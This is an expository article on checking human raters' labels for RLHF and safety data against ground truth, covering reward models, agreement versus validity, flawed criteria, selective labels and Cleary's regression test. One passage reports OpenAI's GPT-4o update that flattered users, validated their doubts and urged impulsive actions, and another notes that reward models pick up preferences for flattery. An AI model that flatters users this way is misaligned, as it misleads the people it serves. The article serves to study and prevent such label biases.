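# Detecting systematically unreliable human raters through differential predictive validity

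## Rater labels as predictions that can be checked

Developers of AI models pay people, called *raters*, to judge what the models write. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, or decides whether a single text is harmful. The judgement is a *label*, and the text or pair of answers being judged is an *item*. Developers train and test models on labels, so a consistent error in the labels can end up in a model's behaviour. Raters differ in how often they are right, and someone who is good at spotting insults may be poor at spotting false medical advice. Labels have *differential predictive validity* when they predict the truth better for some raters, or for some kinds of content, than for others. Psychologists and economists built most of the tools for finding such differences while studying school tests, medical diagnoses and hiring decisions.

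### From labels to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually collect preference labels. A developer hires a data vendor and agrees with it on detailed written instructions, and the vendor's raters compare answers from a recent version of the developer's own model. The labels arrive in weekly batches, and a small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around half a million dollars. For each item, the rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a scale, for instance one with five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced the marks to which answer won. An answer can win even when both are wrong, because the rater only compares them with each other.

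Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. Models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, so a rater who knew the right name would have left the same label as one who merely liked the longer, more careful reply.

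Safety labels usually concern one text at a time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether it was harmful and whether it was factually wrong. In PluriHarms, a dataset that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues analysed in *Position* (2026), raters scored the harm in a prompt from 0 to 100. Some projects collect both labels of single texts and comparisons between texts in one sitting. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each answer for safety, factual grounding and format, and then compare answers side by side.

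A model produces far more answers during training than raters could read. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a second model that imitates the raters' preferences and gives any answer a score. They typically take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores with the labels:

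$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the raters' choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

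Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, those answers score higher, whether or not they are more often right. Lambert lists other biases that models can pick up from labels, such as a preference for long answers or flattery. Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, like mathematics, but they still use preference labels for qualities that are hard to specify.

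### Agreement, self-consistency, reliability and predictive validity

*Agreement* is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same label. *Self-consistency* is the extent to which one rater gives the same item the same label on different days. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. *Predictive validity* is how well a label predicts the *criterion*, the independently established fact or outcome used to check the label, often called ground truth. Researchers can estimate the first three without a criterion, which is much of their appeal.

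Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling teams. They found that teams rely mainly on agreement between raters. Several interviewees knew that raters can agree and still be wrong, but pursued high agreement because outsiders expect to see it.

Hosking and colleagues' study shows how raters can agree on a mistake. Their crowdworkers agreed well, with scores from 0.64 on factual errors to 0.94 on refusals to answer (1 would be complete agreement). In a second round, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or hesitantly, then checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers had reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger when the text sounded confident. The three researchers supplied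 the reference labels, so these labels are an imperfect criterion. But if a confident tone misleads most raters in the same way, adding another rater will usually produce the same mistake and a respectable agreement score.

Self-consistency can mislead just as easily. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else, such as emotionally supportive. This rater may give the same labels month after month, but they will predict the wrong quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examines 541,000 judgements by 21 AI models acting as judges, and reports that high self-consistency often hid a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the comparison. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the left-hand answer is perfectly self-consistent, but is right only half the time if the better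 answer is equally likely to be on either side. Few teams would notice the same bias in a human rater. Harvey and colleagues cite a count finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported measuring self-consistency. Human raters are also often inconsistent.

A score can also be highly reliable and nearly worthless. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies to a panel of AI judges, gives the reliability of an average over $K$ raters when any two of them correlate at $\rho$:

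$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether job, dating and hospitality profiles were written by a person or a machine. In the main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.07 on a scale where chance gives zero, but it was clearly above chance. If we put 0.07 into the formula as the correlation between two raters, the average verdict of 100 raters has a reliability of 0.88. A second panel of 100 would therefore put the profiles in much the same order, but that order would have little to do with who wrote them. If half the profiles came from machines and the raters flagged about half as machine-written, an individual accuracy of 51.7% implies a correlation of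 only about 0.12 between the average verdict and the truth.

Jakesch and colleagues traced the agreement to shared cues. People took grammatical mistakes as a sign that a machine wrote the text, although texts with such mistakes were more likely to be written by humans. They also thought talk of family suggested a human author, although it had no significant connection with authorship.

### Why averaging removes only random error

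*Random error* varies from one label to the next and averages out to zero, whereas *systematic error* shifts scores in the same direction across items or raters. Suppose an item's true level of harm is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rater's score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and all raters underrate this kind of item by 10 points. The average of $n$ scores then centres on 50, and its random error has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{n}$. The root-mean-square error of the average is $\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2/n}$.

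| Raters averaged | Random error | Systematic error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 10.2 |

Increasing the number of raters from 25 to 100 quadruples the cost and reduces the total error by about half a point. It also makes the averages cluster more tightly around 50, which is the wrong value, so the developer becomes more confident in it.

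A bias that affects only some of the labels still shifts the pooled result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose preferences shift under stressful working conditions. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from such conditions, and the conditions move the probability of preferring one answer by $\delta$, the pooled probability moves by $f\delta$ however many labels the developer buys. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair of answers that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits those labels exactly scores the favoured answer 0.12 points above the other, when the two should score equally.

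The last stage of training can enlarge this seemingly negligible shift. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share a vendor and a workload may also make correlated errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and labels within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the shift of $f\delta$. Their values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative, and they have not measured the stress effect, which they propose as a hypothesis to test.

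OpenAI encountered a systematic error of this general kind in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the signals that train GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Offline tests generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company blamed a combination of changes, not the votes alone. Still, user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and collecting more votes would have measured that preference more precisely without correcting for it.

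### A label as a test score

Adding raters does not remove a bias they share, so an auditor has to compare their labels with the criterion. The methods in this field treat each label as a test score and check whether it predicts the criterion equally well for every rater and every kind of content.

The question comes from educational testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces it to T. Anne Cleary, who in the 1960s compared the admission test scores of Black and white students with their later college grades. She defined a test as biased against a group if a prediction rule common to all students consistently predicts grades that are too low for that group, and as biased in its favour if the predictions are consistently too high. She checked for this bias with regression lines, and auditors can do the same with rater labels.

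Cleary's groups were the people who took the test. With labels, the groups are kinds of content or raters. When an auditor compares kinds of content, the items stand where the students stood and the rater stands where the test stood: does this rater's "harmful" predict real harm as well for medical advice as for jokes? Comparing raters is more like comparing several tests that the same students sat. A rater also labels hundreds of items, where a student has perhaps one admission score, so an auditor can often assess a single rater as well as a group. (Test designers use the word "item" for a question on the test; here it always means the thing judged.)

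Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees considered labels valid if a model trained on them predicts accurately, which is a form of predictive validity. This check is weak when the model is tested against more labels from the same raters, because it will have learned their errors along with their insight. The criterion has to come from a source other than those raters. It will rarely cover every item, since a developer who knew the truth about every item would not need raters, so the auditor normally works with a sample.

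### Two raters and 1,000 items

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 items, 200 are truly harmful and 800 are harmless. Two raters, A and B, label all of them without seeing each other's work.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 180 | 20 | 80 | 720 |
| Rater B | 140 | 60 | 160 | 640 |

Four proportions describe each rater.

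| Measure | Meaning | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of harmful items that the rater flags | 180/200 = 90% | 140/200 = 70% |
| Specificity | share of harmless items that the rater passes | 720/800 = 90% | 640/800 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged items that are harmful | 180/260 = 69% | 140/300 = 47% |
| Negative predictive value | share of passed items that are harmless | 720/740 = 97% | 640/700 = 91% |

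Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a rater correctly labels harmful and harmless items. Predictive values measure how often a given label is correct, which is more useful to a developer, who usually has only the label. A's flags are right about seven times in ten, while B's are wrong slightly more often than they are right. Although A labels 90% of both harmful and harmless items correctly, many of A's flags are wrong because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by four to one, and A wrongly flags a tenth of them.

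B labels 780 of the 1,000 items correctly, which is fewer than the 800 that someone would get right by flagging nothing. B's labels still carry information that overall accuracy doesn't show, since 47% of the items B flags are harmful, compared with 20% of the whole sample and 9% of the items B passes. If the two raters' errors are independent once the true status of an item is fixed, A and B will agree on about 72% of the items, but a developer who knew only that figure could not tell which rater to trust.

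## What a rater's labels are checked against

The figures for raters A and B depended on knowing which 200 of the 1,000 items were harmful. An auditor has to choose a source for that knowledge, and a poor choice can make a careful rater look unreliable. The source can be a program that tests answers, experts who examine the items, later events, other raters, or the performance of a model trained on the labels.

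### Program tests and checkable answers

A program can check whether a calculation gives the right number or a piece of code works. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), one language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, and a program marks each one correct or incorrect. For code, the program runs *unit tests*, which feed in prepared inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A good reward model should score the correct answers higher. An auditor can test human raters the same way by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting how often each rater picks the correct one. The same model wrote both answers, so they are often very similar, and a rater cannot do well just by recognising the more polished writer.

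The design assumes that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is a safe assumption for arithmetic but less so for a student's question, where a clear explanation with a mistake in the last line may be more useful than a correct number with no explanation.

Code can also pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests try a limited number of inputs and are strong evidence only about the behaviour they cover. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 33 studies bearing on how researchers check *patches*, code changes meant to fix a bug. Tests can reject a good patch too, if whoever wrote them had one particular solution in mind. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens such tests, gives the example of tests that require the exact wording of an error message. A rater who preferred a patch that failed for this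 reason may have been right.

### Experts, later events and other raters

Experts can judge matters that a program cannot, such as whether medical advice is safe. They can also check facts that the original raters may not have checked. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked 50 answers that raters had preferred in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons published by Anthropic, and found that over 40% were incorrect. The sample was small and came from a filtered part of the data, so the figure does not describe the whole dataset. It also does not show that the raters chose wrongly, because the answers they compared may both have been wrong, so anyone checking a rater's label has to answer the same question the rater did.

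Experts should also work without seeing the labels they are checking. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author labelled 50 answers without knowing which model wrote them or how four AI judges had rated them. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, which agreement among the judges would not have revealed.

Labels can be checked against later events, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. A borrower repays a loan or defaults, and economists have compared radiologists by the cases of pneumonia that came to light after a first reading. But it is hard to trace an injury to a single text, and the label can change the event. If a platform removes a flagged post, the post can no longer hurt anyone, and a correct flag looks like a false alarm. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga,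 Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at a child abuse hotline. When a call worker flags a call, a social worker visits the home, and the visit may make the child safer.

The cheapest criterion is the judgement of *held-out raters*, people whose labels the auditor sets aside for checking others. It shows whether a rater agrees with a wider group, but the group may be wrong. Suppose an auditor uses rater A's labels to check a rater who never makes a mistake. If A flags 260 items and only 180 of them are harmful, the perfect rater flags only 180 of the 260 and so appears to have a sensitivity of 69%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on preference training, calls it "perilous" to have the same workforce train a model and then evaluate it.

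The last option is to train a model on the labels and measure how good it is. *RLTHF* (2025) describes such a test on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The researchers used a reward model to find labels that looked wrong, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, and reversed them. They then trained language models on the original and modified versions of each dataset and counted how often each model beat the one it started from. Reversing the labels raised this win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR, so the reversed labels were more useful as a batch than the originals. But a batch can help even if many of the reversals are mistakes, so the test can't identify which individual labels were wrong, let alone which raters. The win rate also depends on a judge, who may share the raters' biases.

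### Three defects of a criterion

A criterion is *deficient* if it omits part of what matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 patches written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the share of patches the maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. Newer models may do better. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which the tests did not cover, and others because they broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the bug. A rater who judged patches as the maintainers did would often look wrong when checked against the tests.

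Omissions can also affect some groups more than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a health programme that measured patients' need by the cost of their care. In the United States, care for Black patients often costs less than care for white patients with similar needs, so anyone who correctly judged a Black patient to be very ill would tend to look overcautious by this criterion.

A criterion is *contaminated* if it depends on the labels it is meant to check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study of scans for detecting a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The researchers took the surgeons' decision to operate as proof of a blockage, but the surgeons had seen the scans before deciding. Software tests can have the same defect. In one older study that Wu and colleagues discuss, a patched version of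 the PHP interpreter was used to help determine whether it passed its own tests.

Letting a specialist see a rater's labels can greatly inflate the rater's score. Suppose the specialist sees B's labels while deciding which items are harmful, and repeats 30% of B's mistakes. B made 220 mistakes, so the specialist repeats 66 of them. B's apparent accuracy rises from 78% to about 85%, although B's labels have not changed.

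Third, the criterion may itself be *unreliable*. METR also gave its maintainers 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted, without telling them where the patches came from. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They rated around 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of the inconsistency was probably about minor changes.

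Experts can be far less consistent than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI-written replies about mental health on eight qualities. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that they were applying different clinical frameworks, so adding a fourth psychiatrist would not have resolved the disagreement.

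If the criterion's errors are independent of a rater's, a good rater looks worse than they are, and the auditor needs more items to tell raters apart. If the criterion and the rater share errors, the rater can look better than they are. An auditor who knows only that a criterion is imperfect can't tell whether it has raised or lowered a particular score.

### When a good judgement has a bad outcome

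Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, objects to judging decisions by their results at all, because results also depend on luck and on facts the person did not have. For example, a rater might sensibly flag posts recommending a supplement that seriously harms one user in twenty. If the auditor follows one user for each post, about 95% of these flags will look like mistakes, because the other nineteen users in twenty will be fine.

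The objection matters little when the truth is already settled at the time of labelling, as it is for a historical date or a piece of code. When the label concerns a risk, the auditor can compare rates over many items. If 5% of the posts a rater flags lead to harm, but only 0.1% of the posts the rater passes do, the labels are clearly informative. Luck tends to average out, but missing information does not. If a regulator discovered a danger a month after the raters approved some advice, all of them would look wrong. The auditor should therefore compare raters who worked at the same time, with access to the same information.

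Helzner instead tests whether a person's choices fit together. The method estimates how closely those choices follow expected utility, which is the value of an option's possible results weighted by how likely the person thinks each result is. The score is zero for random choices and grows without limit as the person more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility. The method can measure a rater's coherence without an answer key, but it cannot show whether the rater's labels predict the truth, because someone with badly mistaken beliefs could score very well.

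### Taste and contested values

For some questions, there is no agreement on what the criterion should be. People who select medical students call this "the criterion problem". As *Artificial or intelligent?* explains, there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor, and researchers have often resorted to supervisors' ratings, which are also human judgements.

Labels on matters of taste can still be checked if the developer wants to know what its users like. Each label is then a prediction of what other people will choose, and the right check is against the choices of held-out users. A rater who predicts those choices poorly does not represent those users, though the rater may have excellent taste.

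Labels on contested values are harder to check. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, removing raters who often contradicted themselves reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. An auditor who checked raters against the majority would therefore get different results depending on which raters they had already excluded, and the reversals don't show which verdict was better.

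*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters of offensive speech by their self-consistency, so that a team keeps people with unusual but stable opinions instead of treating a minority as mistaken. Self-consistency cannot replace a criterion, though, because a stable opinion may rest on a factual error. Auditors can sometimes separate questions of fact from questions of value. For example, they can check whether a post gives a real person's address, but whether the post is unacceptable may depend on values. If raters agree on the facts and differ only on the values, the auditor has no basis for calling one set of labels less valid.

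### "Whose Gold?"

A criterion made of human judgements depends on whom the developer hires, and Jha (2026) measured how much in *Whose Gold?*. The main data came from MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha also used MT-Bench, which covers a different set of six models and includes 292 items that both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged.

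The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of items, so any tie-breaking rule would have determined the experts' verdict on half the dataset. Jha avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Crowdworkers and experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 comparable items from MT-Bench, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

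Items on which both pairs agree are probably easier than most. Across all of MultiPref, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha treated ties. The pairs disagreed about as often when comparing models of very different quality as when comparing models of similar quality.

Yet in each dataset, Jha got the same ranking of the six models from the crowdworkers' labels as from the experts'. A model's rank depends on its average win rate, and a reversed label in its favor can offset one against it. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

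The stable ranking is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter, because its stability depends on how far apart the models were. The leading gap in MultiPref was 11.1 points, which a shift of two or three points cannot close. Another pair of models was 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The gaps shrink if more models share the same range of win rates. Jha calculates that a change of raters would have an 86% chance of altering a ranking of ten evenly spaced models, and would almost certainly alter a ranking of twenty.

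These probabilities are rough. Jha puts the chance of any change among the six models at 28%, but if one pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change must be at least 38%. The 28% comes partly from a calculation that assumes the six models are evenly spaced, which they were not. The figures for larger rankings use the same calculation and also assume that different models shift independently. Still, closely spaced models will swap more easily, and public rankings often contain dozens of them.

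Anyone who uses the labels one by one cannot count on reversals cancelling out. Jha tested this with three AI judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Whether a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends on which humans the developer asked. The result of an audit of raters likewise depends on whom the raters are compared with. A crowdworker contradicting one MultiPref expert is poor evidence of a mistake, because the second expert might well contradict the first too.

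### When only flagged items are checked

Even a perfect criterion can mislead an auditor who sees it for only some of the items. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists content moderation among the fields with the same problem.

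Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood test result is above some level, so they learn little about cancers that the blood test missed. The bias is easy to overlook, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

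Suppose three raters, C, D and E, each label 1,000 items from the same queue, and half of each rater's items are harmful. Specialists check every flagged item and always judge it correctly. Nobody checks the items that the raters pass.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Flags that are correct | All labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
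| Rater C | 450 | 50 | 75 | 425 | 86% | 87.5% |
| Rater D | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 80.0% |
| Rater E | 100 | 400 | 5 | 495 | 95% | 59.5% |

The auditor knows how many of each rater's flags the specialists confirmed. E has the best record by far, with 100 of 105 flags confirmed, but E flags only the most blatant cases and lets through 400 of the 500 harmful items. Specialists never review the items E lets through, so the auditor's data doesn't include these mistakes.

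Calculating sensitivity from the checked items does not help, because the specialists saw only items that the rater had flagged. Every harmful item they saw counts as caught and every harmless one as a false alarm, so all three raters appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Pavlou and colleagues note that this kind of checking generally makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

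Selection can even reverse the relationship between a predictor and an outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied AI models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors confirm the disease with an invasive test. They may order that test for a patient with a normal ECG because of other concerns, such as symptoms, so disease can be surprisingly common among tested patients with normal ECGs. A model that learns from tested patients may then treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

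Schubert and colleagues measured how often each model gave a higher score to a patient with the outcome than to one without it, where 50% is chance. Among tested patients, three models scored between 74% and 77% at predicting a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery. Among untested patients, the same models scored between 38% and 48% at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days. The change of outcome could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because models trained on forms of the disease that show up clearly on an ECG scored between 68% and 71% on the second task.

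The same thing could happen in moderation. If specialists check innocent-looking posts only when several users have complained, many of the innocent-looking posts they see will be harmful. A rater who judges posts by their wording would look less accurate on those posts than on ordinary ones.

### When raters see different items

Raters may also look different because they get different work. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline workers on night or weekend shifts may take very different calls than workers on other shifts do. Labelling teams also assign different items to different raters, for instance by sending the difficult ones to their most experienced raters.

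If two raters each label 95% of easy items and 70% of hard items correctly, one whose batch is 80% easy will score 90% and one whose batch is 80% hard will score 75%. If a team gives its hardest items to its best raters, an audit that ignores how items are assigned can rank those raters last.

The proportion of a rater's flags that are correct also depends on how many items are harmful. Rater A's flags were correct 69% of the time when a fifth of the items were harmful. In a queue where only 2% are harmful, A would have the same 90% sensitivity and specificity but would correctly flag 18 of every 1,000 items and wrongly flag 98, so only 16% of the flags would be correct.

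Auditors can create a similar distortion when they choose items for a test. Most raters will do well on a set made up of vicious threats and cake recipes, because those are easy to label. In a review of 184 medical studies cited by Pavlou and colleagues, studies that compared separately chosen groups of sick and healthy people overestimated a test's performance about threefold. A fair test needs to include the borderline cases that raters see in their normal work.

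### Random checks, overlapping work and bounds

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to have specialists check a random sample of the items that raters passed. If they check one in five, they should find about 10 harmful items among C's passed items, 20 among D's and 80 among E's. Multiplying by five gives 50, 100 and 400 missed items, and sensitivities of 90% for C, 80% for D and only 20% for E. The specialists should not know which items the raters flagged, or the raters' decisions may influence their judgments.

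The sample also has to be large enough to contain some mistakes. If specialists checked only one in 25 of the items C passed, they would check 19 and expect to find two harmful ones. Finding one instead would raise C's estimated sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and finding three would lower it to 86%. Medical researchers have standard methods for this kind of correction, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that they perform poorly when there are few missed cases.

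An auditor can check some items, such as complaints, more often than others and weight each checked item by one divided by its chance of being checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives two conditions for this weighting to work. Every kind of item must have some chance of being checked, and among items with the same recorded information, whether an item is checked must be unrelated to its true label. The second condition fails if specialists choose items on unrecorded hunches. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, weights based on the true chances of testing prevented the reversal, but weights based only on the information available to the model did not.

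The first condition fails if some items never get checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest filling these gaps with the experts' decision wherever the experts nearly always decide the same way. This method assumes that consistent experts are usually right. It may be reasonable for training a model, but it is a poor way to audit the experts themselves because it counts their shared mistakes as correct.

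The simplest remedy for non-random routing is to assign items at random and give some of the same items to several raters. Everyone who labels a shared item faces the same difficulty, so routing can't explain differences between their labels. Jha could not use PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, because it has no such overlap. The overlap can be small. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters, works when each person labels only a few items, although it needs more items when each item has few labels. If random assignment is impossible, an auditor can compare raters within each kind of item, provided that the records include whatever guided the routing.

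Random assignment also helps when nobody checks the passed items, as long as several raters with different habits share the queue. Without assumptions, the auditor can only set wide bounds. C passed 475 items, so C's sensitivity could be anywhere from 49% (450 out of 925) if all of them were harmful to 100% if all were harmless. E's could be from 10% to 100%, so the auditor could not say which rater was better.

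If the batches were created at random, they should contain about the same number of harmful items. C's batch contains at least 450 harmful items, and D's contains at least 100 harmless ones. Each batch should therefore contain between 450 and 900 harmful items, apart from chance differences. E found 100, which puts E's sensitivity between 11% and 22%, while C's is at least 50%. The auditor can tell, without checking any passed items, that E misses far more harmful items than C.

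The difference between the raters is more precise than the bounds. Whatever the true number of harmful items, E missed 350 more than C and raised 70 fewer false alarms. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a similar, general result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If cases are randomly assigned to two systems, the difference in their error rates can be calculated from the observed outcomes, even though neither error rate can.

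It is tempting to go further and calculate the exact share of harmful items. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give a formula that does this under certain assumptions. With two raters, it divides the difference in confirmed harmful items by the difference in flags. For C and E the result is

$$\frac{450-100}{525-105} = \frac{350}{420} \approx 83\%$$

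but the true share is 50%. The formula assumes that C's extra readiness to flag an item is unrelated to how likely the item is to be harmful. Any competent rater violates this assumption, because the extra items that C flags are the suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many uses, and derive bounds for cases where it fails.

Bounds can also help an auditor choose which items to check. Suppose a new rater, F, relabels C's 1,000 items. The correct labels for everything C flagged are already on record. Where both raters passed an item, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item does not affect the comparison. Only the items that C passed and F flagged are in doubt. If there are 40 of them, F could have made anywhere from 40 fewer mistakes than C to 40 more on those items. Specialists can settle the comparison by checking those 40, without checking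 the other 435 items C passed.

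## Differential prediction: comparing how well labels track the truth

Once an auditor has correct answers for a fair sample of items, the next step is to check whether a label means the same thing whoever gave it. Cleary's method does this by comparing regression lines. In *Test Bias* (1966), she applied it to the SAT, the American college admission test, at three racially integrated colleges. The lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly at the two colleges in the east. They did at the third, in the southwest, where the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased in Black students' favour at that college.

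Her 1968 journal article became the usual reference for the method. Borsboom (2008) calls her definition of bias "highly influential", and official US guidelines on hiring tests adopted it in 1978.

### Correlations and regression lines

*Differential validity* is a difference between groups in the correlation of label and criterion. *Differential prediction* is a difference in the line that predicts the criterion from the label. The lines can differ in *slope*, which is how much the prediction rises with each extra point, or in *intercept*, which is the prediction when the label is zero. If a label $X$ and a criterion $Y$ have standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_Y$ and correlate at $r$, then

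$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_Y}{s_X}, \qquad \text{intercept} = \bar{Y} - \text{slope}\times\bar{X}$$

The regression line depends on averages and spreads as well as on the correlation. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* explains that two groups can therefore have the same correlation but different lines, or the reverse.

Suppose rater G scores the harm in a set of posts from 0 to 100. G's scores and the true levels of harm both average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and they correlate at 0.6. G's line for predicting harm from a score $X$ is then $20 + 0.6X$. Rater H always scores a post ten points lower than G does. H's correlation is also 0.6, but H's line is $26 + 0.6X$. A score of 50 therefore predicts a harm of 50 if it comes from G and 56 if it comes from H. A developer who compared only the correlations would treat the two raters' scores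 as interchangeable.

For the opposite case, suppose G moves to a queue of posts that are all much alike, and the standard deviation of G's scores falls to 10. Each score still predicts the same level of harm, with the same typical error of 16 points. But the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.35, because the posts vary less in harm while the error stays the same size. G has not become a worse rater, and the developer can keep using the old line.

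The National Academies consider differential prediction the more important of the two, because a correlation does not show whether predictions for a group are too high or too low.

### The three regressions

To compare two raters, an auditor puts their labels in one dataset and fits three equations:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X + e \qquad (1)$$
$$Y = b_0 + b_1X + b_2R + e \qquad (2)$$
$$Y = b_0 + b_1X + b_2R + b_3XR + e \qquad (3)$$

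Here $R$ is 0 for one rater and 1 for the other, and $e$ is the prediction error. Equation 1 gives both raters the same line. Equation 2 gives them parallel lines, $b_2$ apart. Equation 3 also lets the slopes differ, by $b_3$. The equations are *nested*, meaning that Equations 2 and 3 each reduce to the one before when their last coefficient is zero.

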